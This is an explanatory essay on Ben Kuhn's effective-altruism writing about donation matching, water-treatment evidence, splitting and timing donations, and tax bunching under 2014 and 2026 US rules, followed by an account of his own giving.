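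GiveWell announced in February 2026 that it would not renew the grant in either country, because it expected the money to do about twice as much good as cash, below its threshold of eight times. Elie Hassenfeld said the mistake had been not paying for an outside check sooner. The surveys cost a little over $900,000, or about 1.4% of the grant. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and, as it explained in *Following the evidence even when it's hard*, cutting its reach in Uganda to 55%. GiveWell is still paying for trials of devices that add chlorine to water automatically, and was considering dispensers for northern Nigeria, where disease is much more common.

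The reversal also affected GiveWell's estimate for breastfeeding promotion. In *Breastfeeding Promotion Programs* (2023), GiveWell reported no high-quality evidence from poorer countries on whether promotion prevents deaths. It pooled trials that had measured diarrhoea, found that diarrhoea fell by about 16%, and used Kremer's water trials to estimate that this would mean about 7% fewer deaths between the ages of one month and one year. So if the water estimate is wrong, the breastfeeding estimate is probably wrong too.

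More direct evidence is still limited. HealthLearn's *What Complex Interventions Tell Us About Early Breastfeeding and Mortality* covers 24 trials and reports that newborn deaths generally fell most where early breastfeeding rose most. That is the opposite of what Kuhn's pooling suggested, but the programmes varied widely and many had other components, which could also have saved lives.

### Does donation matching work?

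Kuhn's other large piece of research was on donation matching, in which one donor offers to add a set amount for each dollar that others give. Effective altruists had adopted it enthusiastically, and some were tripling or quadrupling each gift. *Does donation matching work?* (Kuhn, January 2015) examined whether matching, including at these higher rates, raised more money.

Kuhn first wrote down that he expected matches to help, mostly by bringing in more donors, because they show that someone else is giving and create a deadline. He thought a well-presented match could probably achieve a lot, but that its size would hardly matter, since few donors think about the price of doing good. He gave no figure, but would probably have guessed that a match roughly doubled donations. He then looked through three pages of Google Scholar results for each of several searches and found seven field experiments.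 For each, he tried to work out how a match changed the share of people who gave and the average gift, excluding the matching money.

Kuhn most trusted the trials by two pairs of economists: Dean Karlan with John List, and Catherine Eckel with Philip Grossman. Eckel and Grossman had also run a second, much larger trial. The other trials he could use came from Daniel Rondeau and List, and from Richard Martin and John Randal. In the table, 1.00 means the match made no difference, and brackets give Kuhn's margins of error where he could calculate them.

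| Trial | People asked | Added per dollar | Share who gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlan and List | 50,000 past donors to a liberal US political group | $1 to $3 | 1.22 (1.07–1.39) | 0.96 (0.84–1.09) |
| Eckel and Grossman, 2007 | 15,000 possible donors to a Lutheran charity in Minnesota | 25 or 33 cents | 0.99 (0.83–1.18) | 1.42 (1.32–1.52) |
| Eckel and Grossman, 2008 | About 300,000 people who had never given to Minnesota Public Radio | 25 or 33 cents | 1.05 (0.92–1.20) | 1.00 (1.00–1.01) |
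| Rondeau and List | 1,500 supporters of the Sierra Club in British Columbia | $1 | 1.05 (0.66–1.68) | 1.23 (0.90–1.56) |
| Martin and Randal | Visitors passing an art museum's donation box | $1 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

Matching raised donations in different ways in the two best trials. Karlan and List's match brought in more donors, who gave about the usual amount. Eckel and Grossman's match did not increase the number of Lutheran donors, but they gave 42% more each. Karlan and List also tested three sizes of match and found that offering $2 or $3 for each dollar donated did no better than offering $1.

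Their whole effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004. J-PAL puts the rise in revenue there at 55%, with little change elsewhere, and Kuhn had no good explanation for it. (He also wrote that no trial had found an effect above 50% in any subgroup, which doesn't fit his own figure of 53% more donors in those states.)

He learned less from the other trials. About three quarters of the radio station's new donors gave exactly $42, the price of membership, which the match didn't change. Rondeau and List's trial was too small to distinguish a 30% increase from noise. It had one suggestive result, which was that people whose letter announced a large gift as a challenge to others, with no match, gave larger amounts than people whose letter simply asked for the same sum.

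Kuhn concluded that a match raises perhaps 20% more, "with high uncertainty", and advised donors not to offer more than one dollar for each dollar given. He thought asking the right people in the right way mattered more, and recommended looking into other uses for a large gift.

*Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2011), which he missed, supports that last suggestion. In a trial with opera-goers in Munich, Huck and Rasul sent out letters and found that a charity could do better by announcing a large gift than by using it as a match. Karlan and List had also tested letters that named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor. According to J-PAL, these raised the response rate by 80%, from a base of 0.5%, without changing the size of gifts. The researchers thought people took the foundation's name as a sign that the charity was good.

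The measured effect of a match also depends on which money you count. Epperson and Reif (2019), in a review for the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, separate what a charity receives in total from what donors pay out of their own pockets. Suppose donors would have given $100, and a one-for-one match leads them to give $90 instead. The charity gets $180, which is $80 more than those donors would have given alone. But if the large donor funding the match would have given $90 anyway, the charity would have had $190 without the match.

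One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how the effect could be so small when so many donors say that a match influenced them. Charity Science, a fundraising group, had estimated that its match significantly affected about half of its donations. Kuhn replied that both could be true. If 50 of 100 donors ignore the match, 25 give half as much again and 25 give a token amount instead of nothing, then half the donors have responded but revenue rises by only about 20%. Another reader thought matching must work because big charities use it so much. Kuhn answered that matches make large donors feel better about giving, so charities have a reason to offer them even if the public ignores them.

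That April, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace bought half of the post's "impact" as an experiment in paying people for good work already done, which they hoped would encourage more of it. They guessed that the post would lead to about $600 in extra donations, and paid $600 for their half. They later sold a third of the post's impact to Owen Cotton-Barratt for $400. Kuhn had spent 10 to 15 hours on the post.

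### Whether matches mislead donors

A donation match is honest only if the large donor would not otherwise have given the money to that charity. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Participating in Donation Matching*, wrote that this is almost never the case. His office had signs offering donors the chance to "double your impact", though most of the sponsors would have given the money anyway. Someone who had worked on matches at three or four nonprofits disagreed in a later forum debate, and remembered only one where the charity expected to receive the full sum whatever happened. They may both be right, since an office collection differs from a match that a charity negotiates with a major donor.

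Kuhn surveyed about 60 people to find out what donors believed, asking about imaginary matches by Good Ventures, his old student group at Harvard and a friend. In March 2015 he reported that 38 of 57 people thought the matching money depended entirely on their gift. He believed this was true of a recent Good Ventures match but only partly true of one at Harvard, whose anonymous backer would probably have given much of the money anyway. A reader objected that Good Ventures would otherwise have saved its money for something about as good. Kuhn replied that he was asking only about money for the same charity, because that was where donors were most at risk of being deceived.

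He also asked how people would feel if they learned that a matching donor would have given the money anyway. Of 58 people, 21 chose one of the two strongest answers on a five-point scale of feeling deceived, and only 11 said they would not feel deceived at all. Kuhn admitted that the question was very leading, and he had made little effort to find a representative sample. Still, if a fundraiser expects a third of its donors to lose trust in it when they learn how the match works, it should probably explain the match to them first.

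He advised saying plainly where any unmatched money would go, or running a challenge instead, in which the large donor pays up front and dares everyone else to equal the sum. People in the survey said they would give about as much to a challenge as to a match, except for one person who would have given $5,000 to the Harvard group's match and nothing to its challenge.

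## Deciding how much to give, to how many charities, and when

As a teenager, Kuhn had dismissed Peter Singer because Singer's argument seemed to demand giving away everything. He answered that objection in 2013 in *Spending on yourself vs. charity*, arguing that someone who gave a whole year's income to the Against Malaria Foundation and moved into a cardboard box would have much less to give the next year because nobody would hire them.

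He thought the same applied to smaller sacrifices, since an unsolved problem takes up attention that could otherwise earn money. His example was a second computer monitor. If he were carrying it past a drowning child, he would jump in and ruin it, then buy another. He calculated that the monitor would pay for itself within a year if it made him even 1% better at programming. *It's not utilitarian to live in a cardboard box* made the same point more briefly.

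But you can defend almost any purchase this way, and the 1% was a guess. Kuhn did think that people should stop spending on their own problems above a certain level of wealth, and that this level was lower than most people believe. He relied on a 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that day-to-day well-being stops rising above an income of $75,000. That evidence now looks weaker, because later research, which Kahneman joined, found that most people's happiness keeps rising well past that point. Kuhn could still be strict about small luxuries. In 2015 he proposed that effective altruists make a habit of not eating out together, while the movement was young enough to choose its habits.

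In his 2014 guide, *Giving away money*, Kuhn suggested starting at 10% of income, which people in many careers can manage. This is also the Giving What We Can pledge and the traditional church tithe. He knew a couple in Boston who gave 1% for each year they had been married. Julia Wise, who gave away half, calculated that she could still give 22% if she were single and earning the median income. Kuhn advised starting small, partly because a deduction is worth more to people in higher tax brackets. Under the rates he quoted, deducting $1,000 saved $150 in tax for someone earning $20,000 and $396 for someone earning $500,000. He thought the difference would seldom matter much, since even doubling your income would raise your top rate by no more than ten percentage points.

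### One charity or several

The usual argument for giving to only one charity is arithmetic. Suppose a dollar does *a* units of good at one charity and *b* at another, and you give *x* of your *D* dollars to the first. The total good is *ax* + *b*(*D* − *x*). If *a* is larger than *b*, every dollar you move to the first charity adds *a* − *b* units, so you should give it everything. If you're uncertain about *a* and *b*, you use your average estimates instead and still give everything to the charity with the higher one, however small the difference.

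The argument assumes that your gift is too small to change *a* or *b*. In *How many causes should you give to?*, Kuhn thought this was true of most charities and donors. UNICEF could absorb $200,000 by buying more textbooks, but the same gift would fund 80,000 Hours for a year, and 80,000 Hours probably couldn't expand fast enough to use it well. The assumption also fails for spending on yourself, which is why someone who gives to only one charity still pays their own rent first. You are your own main funder, and your first few thousand dollars do you far more good than your last. Michael Dickens went further in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* (2016), arguing that even a large foundation should concentrate on a few causes, because returns in the best ones are unlikely to fall that quickly.

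Kuhn also had practical reasons for choosing one charity. The donor has only one organisation to follow, and has to compare causes as different as bed nets and preventing human extinction rather than give in to the temptation to call them incommensurable and give some to each. Having to choose should also make donors more careful, because one big mistake feels worse than several small ones. But Kuhn saw that this feeling, loss aversion, could also do harm by putting donors off a charity that will probably fail but would do enormous good if it worked. For such donors, splitting the money may be worth a small loss. Kuhn had no evidence about which effect is stronger, and it probably differs from donor to donor.

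His other objections were about the effect on other people. Jeff Kaufman funded 80,000 Hours because he thought spreading effective altruism was the most important thing he could do, but he also gave to GiveWell's first choice because giving only to meta-charities looked "kind of sketchy". In *2017 Donations*, Kaufman wrote that he and Wise had kept up a version of this since about 2012, dividing their giving equally between direct help and more speculative work. Charities also need predictable income. If you give everything to your favourite, a small change in your ranking can cost it your whole donation. The loss would hardly affect UNICEF, but a small group might not survive it. GiveWell had turned down some of the support Good Ventures could have given it, so that it could survive a disagreement.

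These objections are compatible with trying to do the most good, since they only add effects that the simple sum leaves out. Most of them are weak for a donor giving $1,000 to a large charity. The exception is the objection about coordination, which does apply to small donors.

### A hundred donors

Kuhn imagined 100 donors with $1,000 each, choosing between GiveDirectly and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats people for parasitic worms. SCI does more good per dollar at first, but its returns diminish, so the best division of the $100,000 is $70,000 to SCI and $30,000 to GiveDirectly. The donors achieve this split if each gives $700 to SCI and $300 to GiveDirectly, whereas SCI gets the full $100,000 if they all give only to the charity that looks better.

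He added that the problem is milder when people give at different times, but his example mixes up the charities' names. It has the first 70 donors give everything to GiveDirectly and the last 30 notice that GiveDirectly is short of money, when the first 70 should be giving to SCI. Once SCI has its $70,000, the other 30 can see that their money will do more good at GiveDirectly. Nobody has to split a gift, and donors need to know only how much SCI has received so far and roughly where its returns fall to GiveDirectly's level. Kuhn doubted that charities reported their funding often enough for this to work well.

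Kuhn assumed that everyone knew exactly how cost-effective the charities were, but to give proportionally, donors would also have to know how much everyone was going to give, because the right ratio depends on the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SCI's first dollar does twice as much good as a dollar to GiveDirectly, and that this advantage shrinks steadily until the two are equal at $70,000. If 100 donors give $1,000 each, all to SCI, they do about 5% less good than they could. If only 50 donors give, all $50,000 should go to SCI, and donors who still split 70 to 30 do about 7% less good than they could. Splitting based on a wrong guess about the number of donors can therefore lose more than having everyone give to the same charity.

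The other donors also have to follow the rule. If 99 donors send everything to SCI, the last one should send the whole $1,000 to GiveDirectly.

Publishing your plans helps with this, and in December 2014 Kuhn started a forum thread, *Where are you giving and why?*, where people could do so. He returned to the subject in May 2015 in *Solving donation coordination problems*. A reader later commented on the original post that donors could instead give to a fund run by an evaluator such as GiveWell. The fund's manager can see how much has come in and divide it accordingly, so this is probably the best option for most small donors who trust the evaluator.

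Another reader, Pablo Stafforini, mentioned that GiveWell got better access to charities, and so learned more about them, when it advised its followers to support several. Ben Hoskin had already taken up the question in *Should you only donate to one charity?*, an article for Giving What We Can in November 2013. Kuhn concluded that no single answer fits everyone. He thought the case for giving to one charity was less clear-cut than the arithmetic suggests, but also that bias might explain much of the appeal of splitting donations.

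### Giving now or later

The guide left the question of timing open, stating only that there were strong arguments on both sides. In his interview with Stafforini that year, Kuhn said he was no longer sure that too many people were giving to global health, as he had complained in his critique of the movement. This was partly because he had been overconfident and partly because more donors seemed to have begun waiting to give. He attributed the waiting largely to GiveWell's decision to drop the Against Malaria Foundation, and perhaps to the example of GiveWell employees, many of whom had held back their own donations.

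Kuhn thought there were good reasons to give at least some money now, but he saw more bad arguments for giving now than for giving later, and suspected he would like to see more saving. He also wanted donors to try new uses for their money. A few people who were earning to give had paid others to do independent research, and Kuhn suggested funding scholarships and essay prizes, which were often too small or too new for an evaluator to consider.

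Money that grows by 5% a year is worth about 1.63 times as much after ten years, so waiting that long does more good if the best charity you can find then does more than about 61% as much good per dollar as the best one now. That is hard to predict, because research may turn up something better, or other donors may fund the cheapest opportunities first. The answer may also depend on the cause. *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, a later forum post, said waiting made more sense for donors trying to protect the long-term future than for those in global health, because research was likely to uncover better large-scale projects for protecting the long-term future.

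A saver may also never give the money away. A donor-advised fund prevents that because it can pay out only to registered nonprofits. The donor gets the tax deduction when paying in. In 2014 Kuhn thought these funds were useful mainly to people who would otherwise give more in a single year than the law let them deduct. He also disliked the fees, typically 0.6% a year, because he couldn't see how a $1 million account could cost $6,000 a year to administer.

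### Bunching, in 2014 and 2026

A donor who wants to give steadily can still cut their tax bill by changing the dates of their gifts. Americans reduce their taxable income by either a fixed standard deduction or an itemised list of expenses, which includes gifts to charity. Kuhn put the standard deduction at $6,000. Someone who gave $10,000 every year would itemise each time and deduct $20,000 over two years. If they gave the $20,000 in one calendar year, say in January and late December, they could deduct all of it that year and take the standard $6,000 in the other, for a total of $26,000. In the 25% bracket, the extra $6,000 saves $1,500, or $750 a year.

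In *Donation bunching for tax savings*, Kuhn calculated how a donor's other deductible expenses, such as state taxes, affect the savings from bunching. If these expenses come to *T* a year, and *T* plus a normal year's gift is more than $6,000, bunching adds $6,000 − *T* to the donor's deductions over two years. A donor with $3,000 of other deductions who gave $5,000 a year would deduct an extra $3,000 and save $750 in tax over the two years. That is $375 a year, though Kuhn gave it as $325. When *T* is above $6,000, bunching saves nothing. Holden Karnofsky pointed out that this ruled out more people than Kuhn had realised, including most single people in California earning over about $80,000.

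The rules have changed a lot since then. The US standard deduction for a single person is $16,100 in 2026 (IRS, 2025). People who take it can now also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts (IRS, *Tips for tracking charitable donations*, 2026). People who itemise can deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5% of their income (Greenberg Traurig, *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026*, 2025).

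The table applies these rules to a single person who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 a year in cash, directly to charities.

| Deductions over two years | Kuhn's 2014 example | 2026 rules | 2026 rules, with $5,000 a year of other deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gift every year | $10,000 + $10,000 = $20,000 | $17,100 + $17,100 = $34,200 | $17,100 + $17,100 = $34,200 |
| Both gifts in one year | $20,000 + $6,000 = $26,000 | $19,500 + $16,100 = $35,600 | $24,500 + $16,100 = $40,600 |
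| Gain from bunching | $6,000 | $1,400 | $6,400 |

At the 22% rate, bunching now saves this donor only $154 a year with no other deductions, but $704 with $5,000 of them. In Kuhn's advice, other deductions always made bunching less useful to someone giving $10,000 a year. They can now make it more useful, because the standard deduction is so high that this donor needs them to get well above it.

Donors can also clear the standard deduction by saving up their gifts for longer. *Long term donation bunching* proposed this when the deduction was about $12,000. Under the 2026 rules, the donor with no other deductions who puts three years' gifts into one year saves about $760 a year. A donor-advised fund can still pay the charities steadily. The watchdog CharityWatch notes that the new $1,000 deduction doesn't cover gifts to these funds, so people who pay into one every year have more to gain from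 bunching.

### Where Kuhn's money went

In 2015 Kuhn announced a donation to Effective Altruism Policy Analytics, a small project that sent the US government comments on proposed regulations. *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018) lists the gift as $6,333. Kuhn had been urging other donors to consider small, unproven ventures like this one.

By the end of 2016, Kuhn wanted someone else to choose where his donations went. Kuhn (2017), in *Where I gave and why in 2016*, reported giving $20,000 to the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund that Nick Beckstead ran with the person who supplied most of its money. He also gave $5,000 to GiveWell to pass on as it saw fit and $1,000 to GiveDirectly, which he was personally excited about. He thought he did most of his good through his job at Wave and didn't want to spend long on the decision. The fund had also made many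 grants to groups that he had doubted at the time but now admired, which he took as "pretty clear evidence" that its directors were better at choosing than he was. The evidence was weaker than he claimed, because it depended on his own later opinion of those groups and he knew both directors.

Kuhn split his own donations, largely for the reason he had quoted from Kaufman in his post on whether to give to one charity or many. He wanted some of the money to help very poor people in a way that was easy to explain, and he didn't want all of it to look like salaries for the movement's inner circle. Giving about 20% for this purpose felt like a real commitment without taking too much from the option he considered best. He had meant to give half his income that year but fell well short, mostly because he spent a large sum exercising his Wave stock options.

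Kuhn reached 50% in 2017. He put about 77% of the money into his own donor-advised fund and gave 21% to GiveWell's top charities and 2% towards GiveWell's running costs. (He had intended 80%, 18% and 2% but got the sum wrong.) Riceissa's list shows $46,000 going into the fund, which would make the year's total about $60,000. A new tax law made it cheaper to give more that year and less later. But Open Philanthropy's grants were now so large that he wondered whether his money was "mostly interchangeable with theirs", which again raised the problem of replaceability. A reader suggested looking for things too small for a big foundation to notice, such as paying a talented friend to leave her job and start a project. Kuhn was living in Senegal by then and thought that would be harder to do from there.

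Kuhn considered a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one of them is drawn at random to decide where all the money goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution, so on average they direct as much money as they put in, but only the winner has to do the research. Kuhn decided it wasn't worth it because the pool was so small compared with his donation that he would have had about a 50% chance of winning. In 2018 he again gave half his income, in the proportions he had intended the year before. He admitted that this felt "boring/wimpy", but he had lost touch with the movement and still had no recipient in mind for the 80%.

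Kuhn was still thinking about causes in July 2019, when he published a long essay on *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries are rich or poor mainly because of their political and economic institutions. Effective altruists often divided themselves into those concerned with the long term and those concerned with the short term, and usually put global poverty on the short-term side. Kuhn's essay took a long-term view of poverty. Donors would find this view hard to act on, because a trial can measure how many malaria cases nets prevent over a few years but not whether a country's courts will be better in fifty.

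In *Making large donation decisions as a person focused on direct work*, Kuhn (2021) wrote that the fund held about twice his gross salary, even before that year's donation. He had leaned towards saving in 2014, but the fund had grown mainly because choosing a recipient would have distracted him from Wave. He expected to be just as busy for another five years, so he thought he should probably make a decision.

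He didn't like any of the options. Giving that much to his current best guess felt silly, and he didn't think he would be good at researching charities as a side project. The people he most trusted to choose for him were already choosing for donors with more than a thousand times as much money. He could make many small grants, but a short spell at EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, had led him to think that good projects were scarcer than people to assess them. Some readers disagreed, and one thought he would be better than many at assessing projects. Another suggested that he use his hiring experience to find a promising new grantmaker on a short contract. A third described a few dozen friends who had pooled their research early in the Covid pandemic and together given about $400,000. Their criteria also guided more than $10 million of grants by a foundation.

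Thinking about his reluctance, Kuhn also noticed that the fund held far more than he had ever spent on himself, and that he took great care over much smaller personal purchases. He wrote that perhaps he should take less care over those purchases and spend relatively more on himself, which is close to his conclusion about the monitor eight years earlier.

On his current *giving* page, Kuhn says he donates most of what he earns above a reasonable baseline. He advises people new to giving not to copy him, because he has sometimes spent a long time talking to the founders of the organisations he supports. He recommends that they give to GiveWell's charities instead.
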